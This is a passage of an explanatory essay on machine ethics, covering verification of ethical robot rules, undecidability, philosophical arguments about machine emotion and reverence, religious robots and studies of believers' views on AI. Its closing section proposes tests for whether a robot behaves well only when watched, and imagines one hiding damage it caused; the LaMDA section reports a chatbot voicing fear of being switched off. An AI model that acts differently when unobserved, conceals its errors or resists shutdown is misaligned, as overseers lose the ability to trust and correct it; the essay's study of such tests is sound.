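All three properties held in the runs that finished. A rough count explains the jump in time. Each pair of tasks has three possible results for each of the three laws and two for the tie-breaker, or 54 combinations. Two tasks form one pair, but three tasks form three pairs, which gives 54³, or 157,464, combinations.

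The added assumption rules out cycles in which the first task beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. In such a cycle no task is best, so the robot would choose none. Bremner and colleagues argue informally that distances in real space can't produce one. They also mention a method for monitoring a running robot to detect when an assumption fails.

In the rescue trials, the robot chose among five tasks rather than three. Five tasks form ten pairs, with about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> combinations. That is far too many to search exhaustively, but an ordinary proof can cover them. If the comparisons never form a cycle, one task beats all the others, and each property concerns only that task and one other. So if the properties hold for two tasks, they hold for any number.

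### What the verification leaves out

The model checker tests the formula as typed, which may not be what its writer meant. As printed, the formula for the Third Law swaps danger to the robot with danger to the human. Its condition describes a robot that picks a task although the alternative is safer for the human. The module never does this, so the formula is automatically true and the check doesn't test anything about the robot's own safety. This is probably a misprint, but a model checker would pass the same mistake in a real specification without warning.

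Verification also doesn't check the module's inputs. In the trials, four cameras tracked reflective markers, and the experimenters had told the robot which object was dangerous. The simulation assumed that the human walks in a straight line towards some object. If the person turned round, the module could follow its rules correctly but act on a false prediction. Bremner and colleagues accept this limit. They aim to show that the robot acts for the right reasons given its beliefs, since nobody can show that it will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world.

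Better cameras would only partly help. Winfield, Michael and colleagues point out in *Machine Ethics: the design and governance of ethical AI and autonomous systems* that a care robot has to perceive risk, which depends on context. A frail person is in more danger than a fit one, and a nurse's presence also changes the situation. They knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings.

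The module runs in Python, but the model checker works on an automatic translation of it into Java data structures. An error in the translation, the rest of the controller or the hardware could make the robot break a law that the verified model satisfies.

### From rules to gates

A small enough code can do without a prover while the robot runs. Suppose the mat robot may drive on unless a prayer mat lies ahead and there is no emergency. Let *m* stand for "prayer mat ahead" and *e* for "emergency". Two gates of the kind described at the start, whose output is off only when both inputs are on, are enough:

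- Gate 1 receives *e* on both inputs, so its output means "no emergency".
- Gate 2 receives *m* and the output of gate 1. Its output means "the robot may drive on".

| *m* | *e* | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | on | on |
| off | on | off | on |
| on | off | on | off |
| on | on | off | on |

At four transistors per gate, the rule takes eight transistors, and anyone can check it by reading the table's four rows. The table also shows that if the camera breaks, *m* stays off and the robot drives over whatever is there. To fix this, we can add an input *c* for "the camera works" and two more gates that let the robot drive only if *c* and gate 2 are both on. The circuit now has sixteen transistors and eight cases. In one case, the robot stays where it is because the camera is broken, even though somebody has pressed an emergency button. Before wiring the gates, the designer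 has to decide whether that is morally right.

The circuit no longer contains the operator O. Gate 2's output switches the motor on or off, and only the engineer's notes connect that output with a duty.

Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases. The times below assume a computer that checks a billion cases a second.

| Facts | Cases | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 billionths of a second |
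| 20 | 1,048,576 | About a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | About 18 minutes |
| 60 | About 1.2 quintillion | About 37 years |

This growth affects checking the rules much more than running them. A robot meets one case at a time, and a circuit for a short list of rules stays small even with 60 inputs. Good solvers don't have to check the cases one by one. For example, if a rule forbids driving whenever *m* is on, one step can deal with half the table. But no known method avoids the growth for every set of rules.

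Applying an ethical theory usually requires more than consulting a fixed table. For example, it may require comparing all the consequences of an act. Jakob Stenseke studied the computational complexity of normative ethics and found that most of the problems posed by consequentialist, duty-based and virtue theories become intractable in some way.

### Searches that never end

Rules that use "all" and "some" can apply to unlimited numbers of things, so no finite table can list every case. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it follows from given axioms. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the formula does follow, but may go on forever if it doesn't.

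This makes Olson's test of permissibility harder to run than Bringsjord's. If permission requires a proof, the robot will eventually find any proof that exists. But if permission requires the absence of a contradiction, failing to find one doesn't establish that, however long the robot searches. A countermodel would, so Lokhorst runs a countermodel finder alongside the prover. Some formulas, however, have neither a proof nor a finite countermodel.

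*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) constructs a moral problem in which a robot guard must decide whether to release a villain who claims to have reformed. She has written the control software for a railway switch, and the guard has the complete source code. The guard must keep her in custody if the software could ever direct a train onto a track where people are working, and must release her otherwise, so the code determines exactly one right choice.

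No program can always make that choice. The argument starts from Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop.

1. Suppose a program T could always answer this question correctly.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of any program and asks T whether that program stops when given its own text. If T answers yes, D runs forever. If T answers no, D stops.
3. Give D its own text. If D stops, T must have answered yes, so D runs forever. If D runs forever, T must have answered no, so D stops.
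4. Both cases are contradictory, so T can't exist.

The villain can hide this question in her software. She takes any program B and writes a controller that, given an input of length *n*, runs B for up to *n* steps, sends the train to the workers only if B has finished, and then stops. The controller always stops quickly, but it is deadly on some input if and only if B eventually stops. A guard that could always recognise deadly controllers could therefore solve the halting problem.

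The guard could try longer and longer inputs. It would eventually find a guilty engineer's deadly input, but it would keep an innocent engineer in custody forever.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) draws a much broader conclusion from the halting problem, that computers can't predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them. This is true only in the sense that no single method can predict the outcome of every program. The circuit for the mat always gives an answer, and we predicted all of its answers in a table. Englert and colleagues claim only that every machine fails in some cases. They concede that such cases may be rare and artificial, and they don't say whether a human guard would do better.

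Their proof also depends on inputs of unlimited length. A real switch receives a limited number of signals before someone replaces it, so in principle the guard could check them all. In practice, this would again require the table of cases, with far more than 60 facts.

### Working within the limits

Designers can restrict the logic. Every formula of **E** can be decided by a known procedure, and Furbach and colleagues translate standard deontic logic into a language for which Hyper always finishes. These restricted systems can express less. They can't express Gewirth's argument, for instance, because it makes claims about *any* purpose. Benzmüller and colleagues prefer to keep the stronger logic, because its undecidability often didn't get in the way in their case studies. That is reasonable during design, when a search that hangs wastes an afternoon, but not in a robot that has to act.

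Another reply is to make manufacturers find the proof. Englert and colleagues recommend that they deliver it with their software in a form a computer can check. Checking a finished proof always ends, even when finding one might not. The guard could then release the engineer once her proof passes. An honest engineer without a proof would have to simplify her program until she had one.

A robot that still has to search for proofs while it runs needs a time limit and a default action if time runs out. Stopping and calling a human is a suitable default for a robot vacuum, but not for a robot halfway through lifting a patient out of bed, because holding her in the air isn't safe. Before it starts, the lifting robot should prove that it may complete the lift and that it may lower her again from any point. The time limit also makes verdicts depend on the hardware, since a faster chip may find a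 proof in time that a slower one misses. For the few rules that matter most, it seems better to finish the slow proofs before the robot leaves the workshop and build only the results into its circuits.

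## Judging whether the machine has the attitude

Suppose the archive robot passes every check. Its rules are consistent, its proofs are sound, and it has never damaged the scroll in ten years. The archivists now know a good deal about how it behaves and reaches decisions, but they may still wonder whether it acts from duty or reveres anything.

### A Kantian argument that it can't

The philosopher Dieter Schönecker (2018), in *¿Puede la razón práctica ser artificial?* ("Can practical reason be artificial?"), argues on Kantian grounds that no computer acts from duty. By practical reason he means the power to know the good and to will it. He grants that a computer might run a universal-law test and make decisions that conform to duty. But in his view it couldn't grasp duty as binding:

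1. A being has practical reason only if it can grasp that the moral law binds it.
2. Beings whose desires can conflict with the law grasp this through the feeling of respect.
3. Having a feeling is like something for whoever has it.
4. There is nothing it is like to be a computer.
5. So a computer has no feeling of respect (from 3 and 4).
6. So a computer can't grasp that the law binds it, and has no practical reason (from 1, 2 and 5).

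A Kantian could argue more quickly that practical reason is free while computers obey the laws of physics, but this convinces only people who already think human choices aren't bound by those laws. Schönecker also considers the argument that all thinking needs a self that can say "I think". He isn't fully persuaded, because a control unit might combine information without a self. Feelings do seem to him to need a self, because someone has to feel them.

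Premise 2 is a disputable interpretation of Kant. Kant clearly gives feeling a role in moving people to act, and Schönecker gives it a role in knowledge too. On his reading, reason identifies what we ought to do, but no deduction can prove that we *must* do it; we know that directly, in feeling respect. He cites a footnote in which Kant writes that he recognises with respect what he recognises immediately as a law for himself. But recognising a law *with* respect isn't the same as recognising it *through* respect, and in the same footnote Kant calls respect an effect of the law on us. If the recognition comes first and the feeling follows, a being without feelings might still recognise the law.

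Premise 2 also leaves out beings with no contrary desires, such as Kant's holy will. Schönecker therefore asks whether a computer that always followed moral rules would have a perfectly good will. He answers that it would have no will at all, because willing is always directed at something and a computer's states aren't. That may be right, but it is a separate argument that doesn't involve feeling. The prayer-mat robot has no desire to drive over the mat, so its lack of feeling doesn't by itself show that it can't act for the sake of the law.

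For premise 4, Schönecker uses the knowledge argument, which Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, so the physical facts seem not to include everything there is to know about colour vision. Schönecker adds that we can know everything about how a computer is built and works, and that there is nothing it is like to be one.

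The last claim doesn't follow, and Mary's story counts against inferring it. Mary knew everything about how brains process colour, but this didn't tell her what seeing red is like. If a complete description of a brain omits an experience that occurs, a complete description of a computer might omit one too. So the knowledge argument, if it works, implies only that we can't determine from the engineers' drawings whether the computer has experiences. Many philosophers reject the argument. Some think that Mary gains an ability rather than learning a fact, and Jackson later abandoned the argument.

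Schönecker concedes that computers might have feelings, because if minds evolved from unconscious matter, one could in principle arise from a computer. He thinks this is very improbable, since even a single living cell is extremely complex and a computer is primitive by comparison. He sees no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine. The concession weakens his conclusion from "can't" to "probably doesn't". Complexity also seems a poor guide, since a liver is made of living cells and nobody thinks it has feelings.

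His fallback argument is that even a computer with feelings couldn't feel respect, because respect comes from reason, which for Kant isn't part of nature. But observation can't establish whether a robot has reason in this sense any more than it can for a human being.

### The reply that an emotion is what it does

Schönecker compares saying that a computer feels to saying that a planet flies because it moves through space. Functionalists would compare a frightened robot to an aeroplane, which really does fly, though without flapping its wings. They hold that causes and effects make a mental state what it is, and that silicon could reproduce these as well as nerve cells can. The soup robot that stopped when it noticed the toddler would therefore have had a simple kind of fear.

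Functionalists have to decide how much of the human pattern a machine must reproduce to have an attitude such as fear. Human fear makes people avoid danger, but it also speeds up the heart, affects memory and shows on the face. No present robot is afraid if all of these effects are necessary, but a robot vacuum that avoids stairs would count as afraid if avoiding danger were enough.

Critics also object that a state could perform all its functions without feeling like anything. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, describes blindsight, in which people report that they can't see part of their surroundings but can still pick up an object there or walk down a corridor. Information guides their actions without any experience that they can report, and perhaps a robot's fear could work the same way. A functionalist can answer that people with blindsight lack part of the function of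 sight, since they don't spontaneously describe or reason about what is in front of them. The comparison would then not apply to a robot that could do both.

### Anger without feeling

Vaidya defends machine emotions by identifying some emotions with judgements. He asks whether anything essential to an emotion prevents it from occurring in a machine made entirely of inorganic parts. He doesn't accept a Turing-style test, because a machine could pass one without having the emotion.

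Vaidya's main example is anger. Suppose a colleague has wronged you, and you use meditation and breathing exercises to get rid of both the hot feeling and the tension in your body. You still hold the wrong against them and may act on it next week. Vaidya concludes that you are still angry, so neither the feeling nor the bodily state is essential to anger. A judgement remains, and a machine with general intelligence could make judgements. He thinks rage, however, does require a feeling.

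One objection is that the emotion itself changes as the feeling fades. Vaidya replies that we would then have to count a new kind of anger for every small drop in heart rate. Another objection is that if fear were a judgement, people terrified on a bridge they judge to be safe would be contradicting themselves. Vaidya says they have feelings typical of fear but not fear itself, which is hard to accept about someone who refuses to cross.

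The calm colleague in the meditation example may instead have a grievance without being angry. People often say, "He wronged me, but I'm not angry any more." If they can be right, judging that someone wronged you isn't enough to make you angry.

Vaidya's distinction between anger and rage suggests a similar one for reverence. Recognition respect looks more like anger, since someone can rise for a judge without feeling anything in particular, and overwhelming awe looks more like rage. If Vaidya is right, the archive robot could respect the scroll but probably couldn't be in awe of it.

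### What evidence could separate these views

Schönecker and the functionalists disagree about whether a state that functions as reverence does, but feels like nothing, is reverence. Observing the robot can't settle this, because they can agree about everything it does.

Experiments on people could help with part of the question. Researchers could train volunteers to calm their anger and measure what else changes. If the volunteers still noticed insults more quickly and still wanted redress, the feeling would seem less important to anger. If these effects disappeared too, what remained would look like a mere belief. Either result would bear on whether Vaidya's calm colleague is really angry.

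Engineers can also look inside a machine to see whether a state has the effects that functionalists require. But finding out whether the state feels like anything would take an accepted theory of consciousness, and there isn't one. Asking the machine doesn't help much either.

### A chatbot that professed a faith

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. In their conversations it had produced sentences about God, about having a strong fear of being switched off, and about being a "spiritual person". Lemoine, an ordained Christian priest, said his spiritual beliefs had been decisive in his judgment. He hired a lawyer to represent the program, and Google eventually dismissed him. Most experts rejected his claim.

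A language model learns to continue text from enormous amounts of human writing, including prayers, conversion stories and accounts of people's fears of death. It could therefore produce a convincing profession of faith without having any faith. Chatbots' denials that they have religious beliefs aren't good evidence either, because their developers have usually trained them to deny it.

We believe people who report spiritual despair partly because they have bodies and histories like ours. A chatbot has neither, so we need more evidence besides its words before believing it.

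### Religious robots in a minimal and a maximal sense

Whether a robot could be religious depends partly on the definition. *The Advent of Postmodern Robotic Technoreligiosity* (McBride, 2015) distinguishes two definitions. Under the minimal one, a robot is religious if it shares at least one feature with recognised religions, especially a typical one such as a moral code based on doctrine. This might include a childcare robot that tells children not to eat pork, or Veldan, a small humanoid that an Iranian teacher built from a South Korean kit to show children how to pray, including the prostrations.

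This sense is easy to satisfy. A laptop that teaches prayers also shares a feature with religion, though McBride admits that people would hardly call it religious. He expects them to feel differently about a humanoid that talks and reasons about morality, but they could react that way even if the humanoid had no more devotion than the laptop.

In the maximal sense, a religious robot must experience what Rudolf Otto called the holy. McBride speculates that neuroscientists may one day record a believer's memory of such an experience and copy it into a robot with simulated nerve pathways. A congregation might choose the memory of a revered member and install it in thousands of robots to secure their loyalty. He leaves open whether the copies would be authentic. Even if they were, each robot would remember an encounter it never had, and the manufacturer would have chosen its faith.

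### Would a machine need a vulnerable body?

Jung (2024) argues in *Are Religious Machines Possible?* that religion would have to grow out of the machine's own needs. He builds on Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio's proposal for robots with soft, easily damaged bodies that must keep their internal states within safe limits. Some events would be good or bad for such a robot's survival. Jung thinks this could lead the robot to develop feelings, then self-awareness, and finally an awareness that it will end. Religious ideas might then help it cope, as they seem to help people.

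The evidence covers only the beginning and the end of this sequence. The evidence for the beginning comes from small robots that Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe built to search for battery packs. The robots followed a routine while their energy was high and tried new search patterns when it ran low. The evidence for the end comes from William Bainbridge's simulation of 44,000 trading agents. The agents could get energy, water, food and oxygen from one another, but they also sought continued life, which no agent could supply. They came to assume that there was another trading partner who could supply it, and they collected information about that partner.

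Neither system needed feelings to do this. Bainbridge also based his agents on a theory of religion he had developed with Rodney Stark, so the simulation shows what the theory implies, not whether it is true. Man and Damasio themselves caution that soft material isn't enough to produce feeling.

Jung's route might also lead to the wrong attitude, because a robot that turned to religion to cope with its own end would be acting out of concern for itself. Respect in Kant's sense restrains self-love, and a reverent robot would protect the scroll even when this did not help it survive.

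The anthropologist Robin Dunbar's account of human religion gives another reason for doubt. He argues that religion began with bodily rituals such as trance-dancing, which released endorphins and bound small groups together, and that doctrines came much later, when people settled in large communities. If he is right, a chatbot that discusses God reproduces only the most recent part of religion. A robot wouldn't need to dance to relieve the tensions of living in a group. Still, the way humans came to religion may not be the only way.

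### What religious bodies have said

In January 2025 two departments of the Holy See issued *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. *Antiqua et nova* treats AI as a product of human intelligence, not another form of it, and holds that only human beings are moral agents. It also warns that AI could become an idol, more seductive than traditional idols because it can speak, or seems to. In 2019 the ethics commission of the Southern Baptist Convention published an evangelical statement of principles that also rejected assigning moral agency to technology.

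These positions rest on a doctrine about human beings, not on an examination of machines. They may answer the question for a Catholic or Baptist archive, but they give outsiders no independent evidence. They may also leave room for disagreement within a tradition. In a 2014 homily, Pope Francis suggested that the Church shouldn't turn away a Martian who asked for baptism. A theologian who agreed might say the same of a robot, if it were conscious and could respond to God.

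### What believers object to

Two studies from 2026 asked believers about AI in their religious lives. For *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 practising Hindus from Bangladesh, ten men and five women aged 25 to 63. The interviews covered deities, scriptures and rituals, and what participants thought of AI's versions of them. Several found AI useful, including one man who used a chatbot to learn what was in scriptures that caste rules forbade him to touch.

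The objections became stronger when AI imitated a god. One participant explained that perceiving a deity's presence is meaningful because it takes years of discipline, whereas a chatbot playing Krishna offers the encounter on demand. Another pointed out that in the Bhagavad Gita, Krishna advises Arjuna as someone who has known him through many lives. A chatbot can adapt its answer to a question, but it has no such relationship with the person asking.

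Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, studied Korean Christians. Eight people kept prayer diaries for two weeks, recording what they prayed about, where, and how they felt. Then 21 people, five of them from the diary study, judged four imagined AI services:

- one that searches a user's messages and photos for things to be thankful for
- one that brings back old entries from the user's prayer journal
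- one that asks questions about a prayer
- one that shows similar prayers by other people

Kwon and colleagues asked the 21 participants whether they would use each service and what was good or bad about it. Between 9 and 14 were willing to use each one. Their main worry was authenticity, meaning sincerity and a genuine connection with God. One diarist had asked ChatGPT for a prayer and was dissatisfied because it left him nothing to work through himself. He preferred a Bible app that asked him questions. Another participant thought that people saying a prayer of thanks should look back over the day themselves, without AI picking out the good moments. But some expected to be more honest with an AI than with a person, because it wouldn't judge them.

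The Hindu participants judged imitations of gods and the Christians judged their own prayers, but neither group was asked whether a machine could be devout. Their reasons do suggest that they might find discipline, a relationship and personal effort missing from a robot's devotion. A robot built with reverence already programmed in would have none of these.

Both groups were small, and a larger survey would still measure only what people accept. If every worshipper in a town believed the robot was devout, they might let it carry the scroll in a procession, but whether it was devout wouldn't depend on what they believed.

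### Four tests for the archive robot

The archivists can still rule out some explanations of the robot's good conduct:

1. **Leave it unobserved.** The robot must believe that nobody will find out what it does, while a hidden recorder keeps track. If it stays careful, it isn't performing for an audience. A capable machine may suspect the recorder, so the archivists should also check what it believes.
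2. **Remove rewards and penalties.** As with the prayer mat, this exposes a robot that is careful only for what it gains or avoids, but not one that is careful out of trained habit.
3. **Give it new cases.** They might put a loose fragment of the scroll in a drawer, or bring in a sacred object from another tradition. They could also show the robot proof that a scroll it has been guarding is a modern forgery. If it extends its care to the fragment and reconsiders the forgery, it is following more than a fixed list. But a system trained on human writing may simply know what reverent people do.
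4. **Look inside.** In a program with a prover, they delete the premise that the scroll has worth of its own and see whether the care disappears. In a neural network, they would have to find the corresponding pattern and suppress it, as researchers have done with emotion patterns in a language model. If only the special care disappears, and the robot otherwise works normally, its conduct depended on that premise or pattern.

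The table shows how four simplified robots would probably behave. The imitator predicts what a reverent person would do and does it.

| Robot | Unobserved | No reward or penalty | New sacred object | Scroll's worth removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a no-go area on its map | Careful | Careful | Careless | Careful |
| Fears its owner's punishment | Careless | Careless | Careless unless threatened | Careful |
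| Imitates reverent people | Careful | Careful | Careful | Careful |
| Reasons from the scroll's worth | Careful | Careful | Careful | Careless |

Only the internal test separates the imitator from the robot that reasons from the scroll's worth. The second robot treats the scroll as a reason for restraint, as recognition respect requires. A functionalist might accept this as a simple form of reverence. Schönecker would still ask whether the robot feels anything, which none of the four tests can detect.

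A failed test is also informative, but one failure shouldn't settle the question, because devout people lapse too. The archivists should watch what the robot does afterwards. If it tears the scroll while nobody is looking, it might hide the damage, carry on with its deliveries, or fetch someone who can repair it. They would expect only the last of these from someone who revered the scroll.
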